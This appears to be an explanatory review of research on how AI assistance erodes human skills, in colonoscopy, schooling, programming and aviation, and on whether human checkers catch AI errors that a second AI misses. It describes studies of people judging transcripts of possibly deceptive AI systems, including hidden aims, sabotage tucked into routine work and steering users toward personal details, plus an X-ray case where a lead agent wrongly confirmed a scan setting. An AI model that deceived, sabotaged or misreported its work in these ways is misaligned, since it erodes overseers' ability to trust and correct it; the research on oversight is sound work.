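During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI program that marks possible growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the program switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations without AI from the three months before the program arrived with those from the three months after.

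The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the program, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the program was off, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection fell at all four centres, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

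This measure doesn't show how many adenomas the doctors missed or how often they suspected harmless tissue, so it cannot distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers (eight compared with six), although these numbers are too small to be reassuring.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the image less when AI was marking growths. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may search each image less and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining. Searching less is sensible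 while the AI is on, but it becomes dangerous if they continue when the AI is off.

### Other explanations for the fall

The doctors also became much busier. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors may miss more. The rise came after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the researchers did not record.

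Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. Chance may also have contributed. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if their initial rates came from an unusually good three months. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men.

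The examinations that did use AI raise a further doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these, compared with 28.4% of the examinations they did before the program arrived, though the difference could be due to chance. Most randomised trials have found that such programs increase detection, so the rate should have been higher with AI than it was before the program arrived. A heavier workload or a change in patients would explain why detection was low after the program arrived, both with and without AI. Deskilling could also explain it, but only if it was severe enough to cancel out the program's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues take this possibility seriously and warn that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing assisted examinations with unassisted ones done by doctors whom AI had already made worse.

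Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. If the effect is real, a change in habits seems the more likely explanation. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

### Later studies from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so the table's Norwegian percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

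| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (19) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths with AI. They seem to have kept part of this gain after the AI was removed, but the remaining gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. Experienced doctors' performance barely changed. Their odds of finding a growth after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their odds before it was introduced, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside this range, so the Norwegian result is evidence against a loss that large but is consistent with a smaller one.

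Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any harm may have worn off. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI much, since it did not help them find more growths.

A Japanese study weakens the explanation based on timing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The doctors therefore alternated between working with and without AI, as in Poland, but their detection without it did not decline over three years. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved. According to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations.

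The Japanese study also has weaknesses. Doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill. The researchers tried to match patients examined with and without AI, but the doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients.

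Only the Polish study found a fall, and it was the shortest study and took place during the most disruption. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this result as a signal that needs confirmation, and another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. Experienced doctors may search less carefully soon after AI is introduced, but there is little evidence so far that they lose the ability to find adenomas.

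### Students and programmers who learned with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to learn with or without it. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues. Nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics either as usual, with a chatbot that would give them answers, or with an AI tutor that encouraged them to work through the problem.

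During practice, students with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. The chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The tutor group did about as well as the students without AI, so their advantage during practice brought no measurable gain in what they could do alone. A teacher who looked only at the practice work would have overestimated how much both assistants helped students learn.

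The exam did not ask students to find mistakes in an AI's solutions. But someone who can't solve a type of problem is probably less likely to notice a wrong solution to it, particularly if the solution reads smoothly.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested something closer to checking in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study at Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers to complete a short task using a Python library that was new to them. Everyone could search the web and read the instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the programmers who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. They did particularly badly on questions that asked them to diagnose errors in code, as Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

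The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the task, with a median of three compared with one, and had to work out how to fix them. That practice may be why they did better at diagnosing errors later. Some people in the AI group scored well, mostly those who had asked the assistant for explanations or about how the library worked. However, they chose to use it this way, so they may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with. The experiment also covered a single task and tested people straight afterwards, so it cannot show whether the other AI users would have caught up after a few weeks with the library.

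### Workers who kept what they learned

Learning with AI does not always end this way. Tsipursky also describes a study of 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during customer conversations. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled workers gained most. When the assistant went down, workers who had been using it kept some of their gains. They also seemed to have picked up better workers' ways of communicating.

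Tsipursky suggests that the difference comes from what people do with the AI's answer. A support worker can edit the suggested reply, send it and see how the customer reacts. The worker gets many similar cases and quick feedback, which comes close to Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning. A student who copies a solution makes little effort and gets no feedback. No experiment has varied these features separately, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

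The outages do not show whether these workers became better at catching the assistant's errors. Someone can learn both good phrases and mistakes from an AI, and customers would not always notice the mistakes. To find out, the company would have to insert some wrong suggestions into ordinary work and compare how often new and long-time users rejected them.

### Supervising AI agents

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues applied Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concluded that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent plans the work, gathers the evidence and carries out most of the steps, and the user approves them. The user therefore has fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives, and may lose track of what the agent is doing and why. Repeated requests for approval also make the user less attentive. Beginners may never learn enough to judge the agent's work, and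 experts may trust it too much just outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. As agents improve, users need to step in less often and are therefore less prepared when they do.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping a long plan in mind. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. In their view, better explanations and records of the agent's actions would help but not solve the problem, because using an explanation well requires the same skills that are fading.

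The argument is plausible, but the evidence for its central claim is thin. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns deference and fatigue during the work, and both could disappear after rest or a change of task. They also cite a study that found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. But people who let a machine do part of the thinking would probably show less brain activity at the time, whether or not they lose any ability. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, although 36 participants are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

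A direct test would count how many errors overseers catch without help, have them supervise agents for several months, and then count again. A comparison group would do the same work without agents. None of the studies described here used this design.

### Skills an overseer can afford to lose

Some lost skills turn out not to matter. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of these complications without opening the abdomen.

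This example is less comforting for oversight. The surgeons could let the old skill go only once better tools had made it unnecessary, but overseers are needed because nobody yet trusts the tools to work alone. Still, overseers do not need every skill the job once required. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a programmer who supervises AI can forget exact syntax but must still understand what has to remain true as the program runs and how it might fail. They predict that oversight will collapse suddenly, because AI makes up for a person's fading understanding in ordinary cases and the gap shows only in unusual ones. They offer no data for this prediction, but it is a reason to test overseers on unusual cases.

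### Which skills fade fastest

People do lose skills over longer periods. In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues published a study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. Lenharo reports that when the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Airline pilots provide a more detailed comparison, because autopilots have long done much of their flying. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument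 had failed.

The skills that pilots struggled with included recognising a failed instrument, which is the part of flying most like checking an AI's work. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew also did worse on these thinking tasks. Paying close attention to what a machine is doing may therefore preserve some of the skill needed to take over from it, although the evidence is only a correlation. Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results for the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each one had lost.

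Hand-flying skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) compared 126 airline pilots and found that those on long-haul routes, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely by hand. Hand-flying seems to hold up better than the thinking tasks, as long as pilots still get some practice.

Research outside aviation shows a similar pattern. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of 53 articles and found that performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then score below about 92% of people who have just finished training. People lost less skill at physical tasks than at mental ones. Many of these studies involved people who had only recently learned a task, so a professional with 20 years' practice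 would probably lose skill more slowly.

Arthur and colleagues also found that people lost less on tests of recognition than on tests of recall. A pharmacologist might therefore still sense that a dose is wrong after she can no longer work out the right one, which she would have to look up. This is a guess based on simpler tasks, and her recognition may also fade as new drugs replace those she knew.

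### Do early-emerging abilities resist disuse?

The expectations about objects that infants show may last better than professional skills, because people use them constantly in daily life. Someone who has not checked a robot's video for years still sees cups rest on tables and keys stay where they left them. A person who lets AI do all their sums still judges which queue is shorter. If this hypothesis is right, constant use protects these abilities, whether or not they are innate. Everyday knowledge and a learned skill such as reading should last for the same reason.

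The studies of doctors, programmers, accountants and pilots tested trained skills. None tested whether the same people's sense of objects or quantities lasted better than those skills. Schooling seems to sharpen the approximate number sense, but that doesn't show whether using it less would dull it.

Navigation is a harder case for the hypothesis. Spelke's core systems represent places, among other things, and satellite navigation has taken over part of finding one's way. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, studied 50 regular drivers. Those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more in the meantime.

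These numbers are small, and the drivers chose how much to use GPS. Finding a route through a town also takes learned strategies, not just whatever sense of place infants have. But if the result is right, an ability with roots in infancy can still decline when a machine takes over its everyday use. People's sense of solid objects would then be safer than their sense of direction, because they still handle everyday objects themselves.

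Researchers could test this hypothesis by giving people who are about to start relying on AI two kinds of task, such as spotting impossible events in videos and finding errors in their own field. If the hypothesis is right, their scores should fall more on the professional task when they are tested again a year later. The study would also need a comparison group of people who don't rely on AI, because taking the same test twice tends to improve scores.

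### Practising without AI

The obvious remedy for disuse is practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task themselves and sometimes record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule work or simulations without AI and to measure doctors' performance separately with and without it. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. These proposals are mostly sensible but still need testing.

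The Polish study suggests that switching the AI off some of the time may not be enough to preserve doctors' skills. After the AI arrived, the doctors still worked without it in 648 of 1,382 examinations, or 47%. If the fall in detection was real, all that unaided practice did not prevent it. Perhaps the doctors treated these examinations as ordinary work and got little feedback on what they had missed. A better exercise might use recorded examinations in which experts have marked every growth, so that doctors can immediately see what they missed.

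Frequent practice seems to matter too. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to practise chest compressions at different intervals for a year. Of those who practised monthly, 58% reached an excellent standard, compared with 26% of those who practised quarterly and 15% of those who practised yearly. Chest compressions are a physical skill, and a training dummy can measure each one, so these intervals may not suit people who check contracts or code. Mental skills seem to fade faster, so they may well need more frequent practice.

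People can often regain a skill faster than they first learned it. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and later relearned them. After a month, relearning a list took about a fifth less time than learning it at first. The time saved may be greater for professional skills, which have far more structure, but someone would have to measure it for each job. The experienced Norwegian doctors' steady results are equally consistent with a quick recovery and with no loss of skill.

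Relearning a skill is little use to a pilot who has to take over within seconds, or to an overseer who must stop an agent before it deletes a database. It is more useful where an organisation has time, such as when it changes suppliers or finds that a system has become unreliable. Only people who once had the skill can relearn it. A programmer who has always let an assistant diagnose errors would have to learn debugging from the beginning, preferably from someone who still has the skill.

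## Where human checks catch errors that AI checks miss

Keeping people in practice costs money, so an organisation may prefer to have a second AI check the first one's work. People are worth the extra cost only if they catch errors that the second AI would miss. Complementarity is researchers' term for the gain possible when people and AI make different mistakes and someone combines their judgements well. This requires people to be right in some cases where the AI is wrong, and a way to tell which cases those are.

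### How many of an AI's errors people could correct

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,957 items from eight collections of tasks related to AI safety. Some items were factual or reasoning questions. Others required judging whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. The researchers recruited 416 people online and collected 35,613 judgements. Each item received nine judgements, three from people answering without AI help and three from people with each of two kinds of help. The researchers treated the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

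Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%, but these were partly different items.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either the people or the model has it, would be right on 78.0% of the items (49.8 + 12.7 + 15.5). With Google's Gemini 3 Flash in place of Sonnet, the people alone were right on 13.2% of the items, and a perfect selector would be right on 76.6%.

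More generally, let Ω be the share of items on which only the people are right, and *R* the share on which only the AI is right. A perfect selector beats the AI by Ω and beats the people by *R*, so its gain over whichever of them is better is

$$\min(\Omega, R)$$

A checker who is right only when the AI is also right has an Ω of zero and cannot improve on the AI, even if the checker's overall score is high.

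Ω depends on how often the AI is wrong and on the catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong answers that a human checker gets right. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items and people's catch rate was 36.7%, so

$$\Omega = 0.347 \times 0.367 \approx 0.127$$

People would probably add less than this to ordinary work. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70% and rejected several others because models already scored close to 100%. They also accepted collections in which up to a tenth of the reference answers might be wrong. When a reference answer is wrong, people who make the same mistake get credit for correcting the AI.

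An earlier study found less room for human corrections. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared 420 people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on knowledge questions, long texts, logic puzzles and transcripts of possibly deceptive AI systems. The model was right on 68.9% of the test items and the people on 49.9%. The people were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of items. This figure may overstate their ability, because they were free to search the web and use other AI tools, provided they did not rely on AI alone.

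### Why people add more than a second AI

If people's errors were unrelated to Sonnet's, people would have been right on 62.5% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, just as they were on items in general. Their catch rate was much lower because people and models find many of the same questions hard. The correlation φ measures this overlap. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when two checkers fail on exactly the same items. If *h* is people's accuracy and *a* is the AI's, then

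$$\Omega = h(1-a) - \varphi\sqrt{h(1-h)\,a(1-a)}$$

On the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues kept for their final tests, φ was 0.41 between people and a model but 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. People were right on 64.6% of these items, Gemini on 64.9% and Sonnet on 67.0%. The formula then gives about 12% of items on which people could correct Sonnet and about 8% on which Gemini could. People could therefore correct about 50% more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini could, although people and Gemini were almost equally accurate.

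People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did in seven of the eight collections. Developers train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, which may be why the models make the same errors. An organisation that chooses a second checker by its overall score alone could therefore choose the wrong one.

### When people see the AI's answer first

Shi and colleagues also tested whether AI help made people better checkers. In one version, Sonnet gave its three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table shows the results for Sonnet's three answers.

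| | Without AI help | With Sonnet's three answers |
|---|---|---|
| People's overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong (catch rate) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items on which only the people were right | 12.7% | about 7.1% |
| Accuracy of a perfect selector | 78.0% | about 72.4% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors. With Gemini's help, accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%, while the share of Gemini's errors that people caught fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Anyone tracking only overall accuracy would have thought that Gemini's help made people better checkers.

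The pattern looks like automation bias, but Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected data from the groups in separate rounds and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The help was also worse than it could have been, because on some factual questions the version of Sonnet that helped people could not search the web, while the scored version could. On one set of these questions, people who saw Sonnet's suggestions scored 26.3 percentage points lower than people without help.

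Offering several answers did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's top choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time in one collection of deception tasks, and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a user had preferred. They could not see which answer was Sonnet's top choice, so they may have been following its reasons, which were perhaps more persuasive for that answer.

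Splitting a question into parts misled people in another way. One item asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other Danes. Gemini had identified the right director, but the three raters saw only its answers to the parts. Each rater relied on a different one of those answers and named a different wrong director.

Xu and colleagues found a milder effect when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which it was unsure. Individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% when the model was right. When it was wrong, the rate at which people caught the error went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the two answers did not make people worse at correcting the model, perhaps because an unsure model's second guess is often worth considering. But when the model was wrong, 61% of responses still followed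 it.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Another option is to show people the evidence the AI found but not its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. An AI checker searched the web for evidence, picked out quotations and judged whether each sentence was accurate. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed.

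The AI checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right on only 60.5% and the majority vote on 71.3%. Using the human answers for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried ten forms of AI help on the uncertain sentences. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. They did best with only the search results and quotations, which improved their answers when the AI was right without harming them when it was wrong. This raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. If the system used the AI's judgements for all the other sentences, people must have been right on about 85% of the 280 uncertain ones.

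Unlike a debate, this method presents evidence without arguing for any answer, which may be why it preserved people's ability to disagree with the AI. As people improved with practice, though, the evidence stopped helping them, and help that argued for a conclusion made them perform worse. An organisation would therefore have to retest its checking tools as its staff gained experience.

At the time, people rarely improved on an AI that was better than them overall. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that combinations of people and AI often did worse than the better of the two alone. People struggled most to add anything when the AI was the better one. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people only the sentences on which the AI was weak.

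Their result comes from one kind of task. Careful human raters also supplied the reference answers, so the AI lost marks whenever it was right and those raters were wrong. Rishub Jain led all three projects on this question, so the three papers are less independent than they might appear.

### Errors that lay people caught

Xu and colleagues read the items on which people and GPT-5-mini disagreed, including transcripts in which an AI assistant might be pursuing a hidden aim. People did better than the model when the warning signs were social, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards someone's personal details. The model did better with technical threats such as suspicious links. People also recognised misconduct that resembled everyday fraud, while the model caught sabotage hidden in routine work, such as an amount that didn't match the instructions.

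People also corrected the model on simple facts that anyone could look up, while the model was better at questions that required several facts in sequence. In most collections, people were right and the model was wrong on only 5 to 14 items, so some of these patterns may be due to chance.

Shi and colleagues found a clearer human advantage in judging household tasks for a robot. With the longest tasks excluded, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people accepted. Part of their advantage over Sonnet therefore came from being more willing to refuse tasks in general. The comparison with Gemini is better evidence that people could tell safe tasks from unsafe ones, because people were right in 20 of the 28 disagreements about unsafe tasks,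 and the disagreements about safe tasks split almost evenly, 13 to 14.

In one group of deception tasks, people helped by raising fewer false alarms than Sonnet. They cleared 31 honest messages that Sonnet wrongly flagged, and wrongly flagged two that Sonnet cleared. But they also missed four deceptive messages that Sonnet caught, and caught none that Sonnet missed. Sonnet is the better checker here if missing a deception is sufficiently worse than raising a false alarm.

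An apparent human strength can also come from a test's design. On questions about different cultures, raters marked each of four statements true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one statement true, people won 96 of the 119 disagreements. Their success may have little to do with cultural knowledge, because 1,141 of the 1,227 questions had exactly one true statement, and anyone who expected a single answer would have done well.

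### Deciding when to use the human answer

People's corrections are useful only if someone can identify them. In Shi and colleagues' data, only people or only Sonnet were right on 28.2% of the items, and Sonnet was right in 55% of those cases. A method for choosing between them therefore has to choose correctly more than 55% of the time to beat always trusting Sonnet. If it chose correctly 75% of the time, overall accuracy would be about 71%.

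Jain and colleagues used the human answer when the AI was unsure. This method worked much less well when Shi and colleagues tested it on a wider range of tasks, with 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, and human and AI answers. Even when they used whichever selection rule did best on the test items, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human and AI answers. Some combinations helped. Across all the test items, the best rule for Sonnet and unaided people reached 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. A perfect selector would have reached 79.1%.

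Xu and colleagues measured a gain of only 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%, in a study far too small to establish a difference of that size.

These methods fail when the AI is confidently wrong. Sonnet answered each item five times, and on unsafe household tasks it often gave the same wrong answer every time. One rule counted this agreement as confidence and so discarded 39 correct human answers. On Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Adjusting the confidence scores cannot fix this, because they lack the information a selector needs.

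A selector could instead choose by the type of question, sending questions about social manipulation to people and questions about technical threats to the AI. Shi and colleagues wrote rules based on Xu and colleagues' findings and had GPT-5.4-mini apply them. On average, this did about as well as using the AI's answer every time. It did about five points better on one collection of deception tasks but about seven points worse on the cultural questions. The areas where people do better may therefore be too specific to carry over from one set of tasks to another.

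An organisation could also ask an expert to review the cases where people and the AI disagree, without knowing in advance which side is right. However, people and Sonnet disagreed on at least 28.2% of the items, so the expert would have a lot to review. This approach would also miss cases where people and the AI made the same mistake.

The problem gets harder as AI improves. The models in these studies are all weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Suppose that a better model is right 95% of the time, and that people still catch 36.7% of its errors and are right on 76.3% of the items it gets right. People would then be right where the AI is wrong on 1.8% of the items, and wrong where the AI is right on about 22.5%. When only one of them is right, a selector would have to choose correctly more than 92% of the time to improve on the AI. People's catch rate might also rise or fall,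 because a better model would make different errors.

### Faults that experts noticed

These studies mostly tested lay people, who had little chance of correcting a model on specialised questions. Experts can find faults that benchmark scores do not reveal. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their own jobs at the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of human work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%.

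*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported a second round with six models. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

A model might also overlook the weaknesses in its own work. A company that used the same model to write and review its reports could then approve work that an experienced colleague would send back. But a score of this kind does not measure the share of errors caught. Epoch AI's staff also applied their own organisation's standards, so some of their objections may reflect tastes that other experts do not share.

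*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at an X-ray facility in which one scientist directed a team of AI agents that measured films of tiny particles. The agents operated the instrument, analysed the data and chose where on the sample to measure next. When the scientist wanted a finer scan, with a minimum step of 0.01 millimetres between measurements, the lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct.

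The lead agent had checked what the program was supposed to do, but the scientist then looked at a map of the measurements and saw that the instrument was still measuring points on a grid with a spacing of 0.05 millimetres. Another agent found and corrected the fault in the program. On other occasions, the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong kind of structure, and that the analysis included orientations where the data contained no valid signal.

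The agents also corrected the scientist, for instance when a value was wrong by a factor of ten. Across the three sessions, the scientist's catches of the agents' errors made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all recorded corrections, and the lead agent's catches of others' errors made up 18%, 25% and 22%. These figures cannot show who was better at catching errors, because they leave out errors that nobody noticed. Luthra and colleagues also relied mainly on AI models to classify the corrections and studied only one scientist at one facility.

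Still, the example suggests that plotting what a system has done is an easy way to make human checks more useful, because a person can compare the result with the intention without reading the code. An agent could make the same comparison if told to, but the person in the example did not need to know in advance what would go wrong.

### Which abilities these people probably used

None of these studies tested where people's abilities came from. The table is therefore an inference from what a person would need to notice each fault. It includes the finding that people are better than AI models at spotting impossible events in videos.

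| What people noticed | Abilities they probably used |
|---|---|
| Impossible events in videos | Early-emerging expectations about objects |
| Social manipulation | Early-emerging abilities to judge other people, together with everyday knowledge |
| Familiar kinds of fraud and dangerous household tasks | Everyday knowledge |
| Weak research and design work | Trained expertise |
| X-ray measurements on the wrong grid | Trained expertise, with help from a basic sense of space |

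The dangerous household tasks are the clearest case of everyday knowledge. In the X-ray example, almost anyone could see that the points formed a regular grid, but only someone who understood the experiment would know that the spacing was wrong.

The ability to detect social manipulation is the hardest to classify as innate or learned. Children begin to recognise lies at around four, but an adult who distrusts a request for personal details may have heard about similar scams. The raters may also have learned from experience with AI. Shi and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both recruited from a pool of people who do AI-related tasks, and Xu and colleagues describe this pool as experienced in evaluating models.

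Researchers could separate these explanations by testing people on kinds of manipulation that are common in one country and unknown in another. If people caught only the familiar kinds, they would be relying mainly on everyday knowledge. If they caught unfamiliar kinds equally well, a general ability to judge intentions would better explain the result, though that ability could still be learned. Including people who had never evaluated AI would show whether experience evaluating it made a difference.
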